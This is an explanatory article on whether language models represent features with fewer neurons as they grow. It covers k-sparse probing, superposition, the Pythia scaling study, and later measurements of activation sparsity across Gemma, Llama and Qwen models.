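# Does representational sparsity in language models increase with scale?

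## What it means for a representation to be sparse

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. When it processes a French sentence, a researcher can tell from its internal activations that the text is French. That information may be in a single neuron, one of the thousands of numbers in a layer, or in the combined pattern of many. The fewer neurons it takes to read the information out, the sparser the representation. Whether representations become sparser as models grow matters mostly for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes, because a property represented in one neuron is much easier to find, monitor and switch off than one spread over hundreds.

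Published answers conflict, and much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, counted the neurons needed to detect a given property and concluded that larger models need fewer on average, though not for every property. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) also links size to sparsity, but it defines sparsity as the share of activations a model can lose on each token while keeping 99% of its accuracy. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, examined individual neurons and described a group that becomes more selective with scale and grows in number, but shrinks as a share of all neurons.

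### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, contain the neurons and process each token separately.

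A feed-forward layer multiplies the stream vector x by a matrix W and adds a bias b, which produces a longer vector, typically four times the length of the stream. It then passes each number in that vector through a nonlinear function σ. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GELU is a smoothed version. Finally the layer multiplies by a second matrix V, which brings the vector back to the stream's length, and adds the result to the stream. Leaving out a normalisation step at the input:

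a = σ(Wx + b)

x′ = x + Va + c

A neuron is one element of a. Some authors use the word for any coordinate of any activation vector, but Gurnee and colleagues reserve it for the values just after the nonlinearity. Newer designs such as Llama 3 add a gate, which multiplies the output of σ, element by element, by another linear function of x. For those models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the elements of the product, just before V is applied.

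Even small models have many neurons. Pythia 70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons, for a total of 12,288. Pythia 6.9B, in the same family, has 32 layers of 16,384, for a total of 524,288. A larger model has more layers and wider ones, and its neuron count grows more slowly than its parameter count (43-fold here, compared with roughly a hundredfold).

Why single out the elements of a, when the residual stream is also a list of numbers? Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix to match, and get a model with different coordinates and identical behaviour. Nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 17 of the stream more meaningful than any other direction. (In practice a few stream coordinates do take outsized values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged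 Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame Adam, a standard training algorithm, and think the effect is a side effect of training that the model does not need.)

The nonlinearity removes this freedom because σ acts on each coordinate separately. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. Researchers call these axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages the network to align what it represents with individual coordinates. Alignment helps because two properties on the same neuron interfere with each other, while two properties on separate neurons pass through separate nonlinearities and can vary independently. Other pressures can outweigh this effect.

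### Features, and how neurons carry them

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three candidates: any function of the input, any property that a person could understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last. That definition is the wrong choice for a question about scale because it comes close to assuming the answer. If features are by definition the properties to which large networks dedicate a neuron, then large networks represent features sparsely. Gurnee and colleagues use the second, human-centred definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this is Python code" or "this word is a verb".

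A model's categories may differ from the ones people use. It may have one neuron for French nouns and another for French verbs, but none for French as such. It may also track properties that nobody has named. Partly for this reason, some researchers look for features in the units of sparse autoencoders instead of in neurons. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations using a larger set of units.

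A neuron is monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated features. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is plausibly a cutlery neuron, and Gurnee and colleagues call it faceted to distinguish it from a polysemantic neuron that fires for dice and for poetry. They concede that the boundary between faceted and polysemantic neurons is subjective. Any score for how narrowly a neuron responds depends on the same subjective judgment.

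Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. When a feature is present, it adds a fixed pattern of values, scaled by the feature's strength, to the layer's activations. If the pattern has only one nonzero entry, a single neuron carries the feature. Otherwise, the representation is distributed across anywhere from two neurons to the entire layer.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, points out that people use the term "distributed representation" for rather different situations, and illustrates them with coloured shapes borrowed from the neuroscience literature. A network with one neuron per colour and one per shape represents "green square" with two neurons, each with a clear meaning. Olah calls this composition. Another network might assign every coloured shape an arbitrary on-off pattern. Four neurons have sixteen such patterns, enough for sixteen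 coloured shapes, but no neuron means much by itself. In a third, trivial case, the network has no more features than neurons and has rotated the features away from the neuron axes.

The four-neuron code is an extreme form of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, or more features than neurons in a feed-forward layer. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Representing features along nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look faintly active as well. If most features are absent most of the time, a nonlinearity can filter out much of this noise, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

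Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron, distribution of a single feature, and superposition of a whole layer. A researcher can establish either of the first two by studying one neuron or one feature, but demonstrating superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, by the pigeonhole principle, but it does not imply distributed features. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each carry one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. That makes 200 features, each on a single neuron, and later layers can distinguish the two features on a neuron by the kind of text. A layer can also have polysemantic neurons and distributed features without superposition, as the small layer in the example below does.

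### Three quantities with one name

Representational sparsity is a property of a feature. To measure it, a researcher trains a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons, to predict whether the feature is present, and checks how small k can be before the predictions get worse. The predictions are usually scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that have the feature) and recall (the share of cases with the feature that the probe flags). The number of neurons a feature needs therefore depends on the minimum F1 the researcher accepts.

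Activation sparsity is the share of neurons whose activation is zero or negligible while the model processes a given token. Researchers normally average it over a large sample of text. Measuring it requires neither labels nor a definition of a feature. ReLU sets inactive neurons to exactly zero, but with GELU researchers have to decide how small an activation must be to count as negligible.

Selectivity is how narrowly an individual neuron responds to a single feature or, in some studies, how narrowly its output promotes one. A monosemantic neuron is maximally selective.

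Neuroscientists studying biological neurons ran into a similar confusion, between two measures of sparseness that use the same formula. For n responses, sparseness is (1 − A) / (1 − 1/n), where A is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares. It is 0 if all n responses are equal and 1 if only one differs from zero. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies the formula to one unit's responses across n stimuli, which gives "lifetime" sparseness, and to the responses of n units to one stimulus, which gives "population" sparseness. Lifetime sparseness corresponds to selectivity, and population sparseness to activation sparsity. According to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), earlier studies seemed to treat the two as interchangeable.

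### A layer of eight neurons

An invented example shows how far the three quantities can diverge. One version of a layer has eight neurons and a larger version has sixteen. Each neuron is either on or off. The text contains four kinds of token in equal numbers: French words, Python code, words in capitals, and plain tokens with none of these features. No token has more than one feature. After training, the neurons in the two versions respond as follows.

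| The neuron responds to | Small layer | Enlarged layer |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 0 | 1 |
| Python only | 0 | 1 |
| Capitals only | 0 | 1 |
| French and Python | 2 | 0 |
| French and capitals | 2 | 0 |
| Python and capitals | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 7 |
| None of the three | 2 | 6 |
| Total neurons | 8 | 16 |

In the small layer, one neuron fires on every French token and on an equal number of Python tokens. As a detector of French, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 rises to 1 if a second neuron, which fires on French and capitals, must also be on. Detecting French therefore takes two neurons, and by symmetry so does detecting Python or capitals. In the enlarged layer, each feature takes only one neuron, so representational sparsity is higher.

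Enlarging the layer has not changed its activation sparsity. A French token activates four of the eight neurons in the small layer and eight of the sixteen in the enlarged one (the French neuron and the seven that respond to every feature). The same proportions hold for Python and capitals, and plain tokens activate no neurons in either layer.

Selectivity has gone down on average. Each neuron that fires in the small layer responds to two features. In the enlarged layer, three neurons respond to one feature and seven respond to three, for an average of 2.4.

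The probe and the average give different results because a probe uses only the best neuron for a feature. One neuron that responds only to French is enough, however many unselective neurons surround it, whereas the average counts the unselective ones too. Selectivity and activation sparsity differ because they divide the same count by different numbers. The enlarged layer has 24 pairings of a neuron with a feature that activates it. Dividing 24 by the three features shows that each token with a feature activates eight neurons. Dividing it by the ten neurons that ever fire gives an average of 2.4 features per neuron. The six silent neurons count towards activation sparsity but have no selectivity to measure.

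The example also shows that the number of neurons needed to read a feature can fall while the number it activates rises. Enlarging the layer halves the number needed to read French, but French now activates eight neurons instead of four, so by that count its representation has become more spread out.

The three quantities can also move together. If five of the seven indiscriminate neurons stopped firing, the enlarged layer would be sparser by all three measures: one neuron per feature, thirteen of sixteen neurons off on each feature-bearing token, and 1.8 features per firing neuron. Which version real models resemble is an empirical question, and a trend in one quantity is weak evidence about the other two.

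"Sparsity" has other uses in machine learning that are easy to mistake for these. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's connection weights that equal zero, regardless of the activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, so by design most neurons never run on that token. Elhage and colleagues call features in their toy models sparse when they rarely occur in the input, which is a property of the data.

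## The view that larger models represent features with fewer neurons

The claim that larger models represent features more sparsely comes from Gurnee and colleagues, and most of the later debate starts from their work. They trained k-sparse probes for over a hundred features on seven language models of different sizes. Sparsity increased with scale on average, but features differed considerably, and for a few the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

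### How a k-sparse probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how sparsely a layer represents "this text is French". She collects passages in French and in other languages, labels each one as French or not, runs it through the model, and records the activation of every neuron in the layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "French" if the total is positive. In a k-sparse probe, all but k of the coefficients are zero.

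A probe's result depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If every example in the dataset is a person's name, the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for political content in general. If the negative examples are random tokens, it cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people. Researchers have to guess which correlated properties a neuron might plausibly respond to and include examples that separate them.

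Choosing the k neurons is the hard part computationally. Even a layer of 2,048 neurons, the narrowest in the study, contains about 1.4 billion different sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began with a crude filter, which scores each neuron j separately:

s_j = | mean activation of j with the feature − mean activation of j without it |

They kept the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then narrowed the set further using several methods, two of which were new to probing.

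Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest coefficients, retrains on the rest and repeats. In the experiments on scale, the number of neurons kept, k, went from 256 down to 1. Retraining at each step matters because neurons carry overlapping information. Two near-duplicates may share the weight between them, so each looks unimportant until the other is removed. The procedure is still greedy, since a neuron dropped early never returns, so the final set may not be the best one of its size.

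Optimal sparse probing deals with that problem when k is small. It chooses the neurons and fits their coefficients as a single optimisation problem, tightening a bound on how well any other set could do until it can prove that none would do better. Because this is slow, Gurnee and colleagues ran it on only the top 50 neurons in each layer, with a limit of one minute, and at larger k it often ran out of time. The result is therefore guaranteed to be optimal only among those 50 preselected neurons, and only when the search finished within the limit.

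In practice the choice of method made little difference. Averaged over models and features, with the best layer taken for each, these were the F1 scores on held-out examples, which the probes had not seen in training:

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in means | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.3 |
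| Largest coefficients in a dense probe | 0.82 | 0.91 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.83 | 0.90 | 53.0 |

The best single neuron achieves most of the score of the best eight. But the random baseline is also high, with five randomly chosen neurons reaching an F1 of 0.7.

To compare model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues used a different baseline, a probe on k random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. If a larger model just had more information about French throughout the layer, probes on the random mixtures would improve too. A probe on k selected neurons outperforming this baseline indicates that the information is concentrated in particular neurons.

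### Seven models and over a hundred features

The models belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text (a large public collection called the Pile), in the same order and for the same number of steps, so they differ in size but not in the amount of training data. Gurnee and colleagues used the original release, v0, which EleutherAI has since updated.

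| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The larger models differ from the smaller ones in shape as well as size. Pythia 1B has fewer layers than Pythia 410M, but each layer is twice as wide.

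Gurnee and colleagues divided the ten categories of features into yes-or-no tasks. For example, "which programming language is this?" became nine tasks, one for each language. This produced more than 150 tasks, although some are opposites, such as male and female.

| Category | Tasks | Examples | Activations given to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 9 | French, Greek | Mean over the passage |
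| Programming language | 9 | Python, Go | Mean over the file, without its first 50 tokens |
| Source of the document | 9 | Wikipedia, patents | Mean over the passage |
| Part of speech | 16 | Verb, pronoun | Single tokens |
| Grammatical relation | 29 | Subject, object | Single tokens |
| Word form | 22 | Past tense, plural | Single tokens |
| Plain text | 11 | All capitals, contains a digit | Single tokens |
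| Compound words | 21 | "Social security", "side effects" | Last token of the compound |
| LaTeX (markup for scientific papers) | 14 | Superscript, denominator | Single tokens |
| Facts about people | 17 | Is a singer, is alive | Tokens of the surname |

Some details of the method help prevent the probes from relying on shortcuts. Source files often open with a licence notice in English, so the probe skips the first 50 tokens. For facts about people, the probe uses only the surname, because a first name alone often indicates gender. The same person appears at most three times in each dataset, so that a neuron that responds to one celebrity is not mistaken for one that responds to singers. Other shortcuts are still possible, because the passages in different natural languages all come from European Parliament proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the probes could be detecting a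 style or a topic instead of the language.

For every model, feature and value of k, they trained a probe on each layer, kept the best held-out F1 and averaged these scores within the category:

score(model, category, k) = mean over features of [ maximum over layers of F1 ]

Plotting this against k gives one curve per model. A category is sparser in a larger model if that model's curve stays higher as k shrinks towards 1. The study measures how well a given small number of neurons does. This is closely related to how many neurons a feature needs, but doesn't require choosing a minimum F1. Because the study takes the best layer, deeper models get more attempts.

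### What changed with size

Representations of programming languages and facts about people became sparser as the models grew. Representations of part of speech and compound words hardly changed between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. The smallest models seemed to represent some of the simplest plain-text features more sparsely than larger models did.

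The overall average depends on the mix of tasks. Nearly half of the tasks are grammatical (part of speech, grammatical relation and word form), and a study with more tasks on facts about people and fewer on grammar might have found a steeper trend. The results for separate categories are therefore more useful than the average.

Results for individual features are messier still. Gurnee and colleagues took the best single neuron for each feature in each model and plotted its F1 against model size. They describe four patterns:

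- A dedicated neuron appears. No neuron in the small models detects the feature well, and above some size one does.
- The feature splits. The best single neuron gets *worse* as the model grows, apparently because several neurons for narrower features have replaced one for the broad feature.
- Nothing much changes, which is the case for many features.
- The score goes up and down between sizes with no visible order.

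They attribute the first pattern to larger models learning rarer features, and the third to features that even the smallest model has already learned. Their example of splitting is text in capitals. A small model may have one neuron for all of it, while a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons instead of one.

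The researchers interpret the falling scores as evidence of splitting, but they did not track a neuron in a small model to its successors in a larger one. They propose doing this by training a probe to predict the broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower neurons, but leave the experiment for future work. The erratic pattern is also hard to interpret because, with only one trained model at each size, an effect of size can't be distinguished from chance variation between training runs.

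A single neuron can score highly for a feature without representing the feature named in the label. The neurons that best identified athletes in a particular sport responded to nearly any word connected with that sport, and the ice hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada. A model with a good Canada neuron will therefore seem to represent "is an ice hockey player" sparsely, at least on this dataset.

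Neurons can also fail to match textbook categories of grammar. In Pythia 6.9B, one neuron fires on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. If models of every size divide up verbs differently from textbooks, no single neuron will match a textbook category well, which may partly explain why part-of-speech scores stay flat.

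### Compound words in the early layers

The study's clearest example of features spread over several neurons comes from the early layers. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is hard to work out from the two words separately. Even "Harvard" is split into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it. Earlier work had suggested that the first few feed-forward layers join such pieces into meaningful units. There are far more common word sequences than neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues expected to find superposition in these layers.

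The experiment used 21 compounds whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Each compound had 2,000 snippets ending in the whole compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by something else. The probe had to identify the whole compound from the activations at the last token.

Many single neurons detected a particular phrase, such as "prime factors" or "social security", almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the same neurons on much broader text, each one fired on a large assortment of unrelated phrases. A neuron in the second layer of Pythia 70M fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When they ran it over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those examples would have taken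 it for a detector of a German word stem. Larger models also have neurons like this. Gurnee and colleagues show the same behaviour in neuron 0 of the second layer in all seven models.

Three such neurons, all in one early layer, together represent "social security". Each fires on that phrase and mostly stays off when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on many other phrases, some more strongly, but these phrases are different for each neuron. Adding the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample.

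To see why the sum works, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 1 on "social security" and up to 2 on its other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. No threshold on a single neuron can isolate the compound. But the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them without error. It also helps that only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two compounds never activate the same neurons at once.

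The model probably uses more than three neurons to represent "social security". In the early layers of Pythia 1B, between one and five neurons usually stood out for each compound, but all of the top 50 still had high F1 scores. They were also better detectors than the top 50 of a set of random directions, which is evidence that neurons are meaningful units in these layers. Gurnee and colleagues then measured logistic loss, which penalises unconfident predictions as well as wrong ones. It fell steadily as they allowed more neurons and levelled off after a fairly sharp bend. They suggest that the bend may mark the number of neurons the model uses. A classifier only needs to get the answer right, but a model's later layers benefit from a wide margin, because inputs that it nearly misclassifies add noise to what those layers receive. The smallest k that suffices for classification therefore probably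 underestimates how widely the model spreads a feature.

They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights, starting from an idealised case. Suppose n features, only one of which is ever present, have to share two dimensions. Place them at equal distances around a circle of radius α, so that the angle between neighbours is θ = 360°/n. To read out a feature, take the dot product of the current activation with that feature's position, add a bias b and apply ReLU. If the feature is present, the dot product is α². If its neighbour is present instead, the dot product is α² cos θ, and features further round the circle give less. The output should be 1 in the first case and 0 in all others, which requires

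α² + b = 1

α² cos θ + b = 0

and therefore

α² = 1 / (1 − cos θ), b = −cos θ / (1 − cos θ)

This gives α ≈ 1.2 and b ≈ −0.45 for five features, and α ≈ 4.5 and b ≈ −19.4 for twenty. The weights must be larger and the bias more negative when more features share the space.

The early layers of all seven Pythia models have this signature. Gurnee and colleagues infer from this that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use much more superposition than the rest. I find this less convincing than the evidence from the three neurons for "social security", because the derivation is about features packed into the residual stream, not into neurons. Gurnee and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and accept that something else could produce the same weights.

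### Context neurons in the middle layers

By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond almost exclusively to one feature of a whole passage (the language of a text, the programming language of a file or the source of a document). They call these context neurons, found mostly in the middle layers, and show examples for French, Go code and documents from the US patent office.

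The probes found these neurons using activations averaged over a passage, which cannot distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's activation on every token and found that the French neuron was active on French tokens generally. They also looked for the tokens on which a neuron's activation depended most on context, which gave a clue to its function. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3,108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B activates on it only in Go code. Such neurons seem to help the model distinguish identical tokens that mean different things in different settings. Ablating one raises the model's loss mainly on the kind of text it responds to, although the effect is far smaller in the largest model than in the smallest.

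The neurons match human categories closely but imperfectly. Many of the code neurons do not activate inside comments, which are part of a source file but written in ordinary prose, and the French neuron activates on French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues think these exceptions fit the neurons' apparent role. They may be right, but the exceptions also make it hard to say what would count as a counterexample. They also cannot rule out that a neuron responds to a very rare second feature missing from their samples. They say the neurons appear to be monosemantic but that current methods cannot prove it.

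Context neurons account for part of the trend with model size, because some context features have a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Pythia 70M already has neurons for individual natural languages, so those features could become only slightly sparser with scale.

### Features that needed many neurons

Gurnee and colleagues report two sets of features for which sparse probes failed but dense probes, which use many neurons, were fairly accurate. One set was prefixes and suffixes. These are properties of a single token, and the token's embedding encodes them before the first layer runs, so there is little need for a feed-forward layer to compute them again.

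The other was falsehood. They looked for a neuron that signals a false statement, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Probes limited to a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept improving as they allowed more neurons, and even in the best layer it reached 90% only at around 1,024. They think even this probe more likely detected a diffuse reaction to an unexpected completion than falsehood itself. Their filter kept only 1,024 neurons per layer, so it is also unclear whether accuracy would have kept improving with more.

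*H-Neurons* (2025) later found a sparser result on a related problem, using sparse linear probes to look for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning false statements that a model itself generates. In six models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, small sets of neurons predicted hallucinations better than random sets did, often by more than 10 percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier result, because reading a false sentence is different from making one up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and found that 19 of the 22 chosen neurons correlated strongly with other inputs to the probe, and that resampling the data changed the selection somewhat. A small set of neurons was therefore enough to predict hallucinations, but other small sets might have worked equally well.

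Gurnee and colleagues also report a negative result for facts about people, one of the two categories in which larger models were clearly sparser. They ablated the neurons that best indicated gender, occupation and whether a person was alive, then prompted the model to classify people by those properties. Ablating a single neuron had very little effect. Either the model had computed the fact earlier and the neuron merely responded to it, or other neurons carried the same information as a backup. In both cases, the model does not depend on that neuron to use the fact, even though the fact is easy to read from it.

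### Tests on other model families

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of their study. All seven models come from one family and were trained on the same data. The largest of the seven has 6.9 billion parameters, more than an order of magnitude fewer than frontier models had in 2023, and they acknowledge that the largest language models may work in ways their analysis misses. Every feature they studied was a yes-or-no property, so the results may not carry over to continuous quantities. They nonetheless expected their basic findings to hold for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

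That expectation has had little direct testing. The central experiment compared several sizes of model within the Pythia family. Many researchers have since used k-sparse probes, but no one appears to have repeated that comparison on another family. The closest studies vary something other than model size.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, followed the original method most closely. They trained probes for 58 features on 12 models, with k from 1 to 64, and again took the best layer for each feature. By their measure, the feed-forward blocks of mixture-of-experts models (the experts) have more monosemantic neurons than the layers of dense models. Single neurons in the experts often reached nearly the highest possible F1, much higher than single neurons in dense models. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found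 the same kind of gap for features related to personalisation.

Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, two models from the same developer with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its parameters on any token, and its representations were much sparser. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing matters more than raw capacity. If so, parameter count is a poor guide to representational sparsity across different designs.

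However, OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons (16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each), three times as many as OLMo-7B, which has about 350,000. By neuron count, OLMoE is the larger model, so its advantage is what the original claim would predict. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens before probing. Their collection includes a smaller dense model from the same family, OLMo-1B, but they draw no conclusion from it about the effect of size.

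*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides a better test of the finding about compound words. It probed neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and compared them with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a large dictionary of units, only a few of them active at once. Across 113 classification tasks, the neurons did as well as the transcoders or better in every model. Transcoders consistently did better only on the tasks that used two-word phrases from the original study.

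Shabalin and Piotrowski then extended the test to 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons still appeared to do very well, with a mean AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the right phrase for almost none of the phrases when the units were neurons, compared with 75.6% when they were transcoder units. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, where neurons that separate a phrase from its near neighbours also respond to many other kinds of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski's result suggests that dense models still keep such phrases in superposition several years and several model families after Pythia.

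The exception was again a mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, in which the selected neuron's strongest activation fell on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases. Each of its layers has about 92,000 neurons, more than four times as many as a layer of the dense Gemma 3 27B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the additional neurons allow for such narrow features.

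## Whether larger models activate a smaller share of their neurons

Studies disagree on whether larger language models activate a smaller share of their neurons. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues report that in Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons a researcher can switch off on each token with almost no loss of accuracy rises from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 74% at 27 billion. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes and found that the active share changed by less than 3 percentage points between 0.1 billion and 1.2 billion parameters. Both results could be right, because the two size ranges barely overlap and the two groups define an inactive neuron differently.

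### Counting zeros in ReLU models

The claim that larger transformers activate a smaller share of their neurons goes back to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, by Li, You and colleagues (2023). They studied a version of Google's T5 language model that uses ReLU, so they could count the neurons with nonzero output. Before training, about half the neurons in a layer fire on any token, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% fired in T5-Base, and individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%.

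Larger versions of T5 had a smaller percentage of their neurons active. Because these versions are both deeper and wider, Li and colleagues also varied depth and width separately. Many of the middle layers in a 32-layer model had fewer than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower models went that low. Widening the layers lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number, so whether the wider model counts as sparser depends on the purpose. The percentage matters to an engineer who wants to skip computation, but someone trying to work out what a model does with one token has more active neurons to examine.

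Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, confirmed the effect of width but not of depth. In small decoder-only models (the design of nearly all current language models), layers of 32,768 neurons activated a smaller share of their neurons per token than layers of 8,192. There was no clear trend across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers. They suggest that width has this effect because a model needs some minimum number of neurons, and further ones add less and less.

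Another of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. They counted how many neurons each layer of a trained model used at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, then trained a new model with layers of exactly those widths. Each layer of the new model left roughly the same share of its neurons unused as before, whereas it should have used nearly all of them if the original's unused neurons had been surplus. The first layer had used 22.7% of its 32,768 neurons, and its replacement used 18.2% of 7,455. The new model also performed substantially worse.

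Zero counts can also rise because more neurons are dead, meaning they never fire on any text in a large sample. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that dead neurons become more common with size in OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta, and make up over 70% of some layers in the 66-billion-parameter version. Suppose that 10% of the working neurons in a layer fire on each token. The layer is 90% sparse if no neurons are dead and 97% sparse if 70% are, even though the working neurons behave the same in both cases. Dead neurons do not explain every case, since Li and colleagues found none in the T5-Base layer they examined most closely.

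To look for the cause of the sparsity, they trained image classifiers, which have the same kind of feed-forward layer as language models, on photographs with random labels and on images made of random pixels. Neither dataset contained anything worth learning, but in both cases fewer than 10% of the neurons in every layer were active after training.

Their explanation concerns the start of training. Write the network's output as the sum of v_j σ(p_j) over all neurons j in its last hidden layer, where p_j is the input to neuron j and v_j is its vector of output weights. If the target is y and the loss is half the squared error, then for any neuron i that is active,

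∂L/∂p_i = Σ_j σ(p_j) ⟨v_j, v_i⟩ − ⟨y, v_i⟩

Initially the output weights are random, with mean zero, and unrelated to one another and to y. On average, every term cancels except the one where j = i, which leaves p_i times the mean squared length of v_i. This term is positive, so gradient descent tends to lower the activation of every active neuron. The argument no longer applies once the weights have adapted to the data, but in T5 the active share kept falling for some time and then levelled off. A low active share is therefore weak evidence that neurons correspond to anything a person would recognise.

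### How many neurons released models can do without

Counting zeros doesn't work for most current models because they use smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU. Both multiply the input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input, so the output is almost never exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues instead measured how many neurons they could set to zero before a model got worse.

Their method, the top-p rule, ranks the neurons in a layer by absolute activation for each token. It keeps the largest until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the layer's total and sets the rest to zero, so a lower p removes more neurons. For example, if six neurons have absolute activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three neurons, and the sparsity is 50%.

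They applied the same p to every layer and tested the model on nine benchmarks of reasoning, reading and factual knowledge. The *critical sparsity* is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They measured it for several vectors inside the feed-forward layer, and the table below gives the values for the neurons. The last column is the average number of neurons left per layer in the base model at its critical sparsity.

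| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, base model | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned | Neurons kept per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
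| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8,960 | 50.5% | 52.9% | 4,400 |
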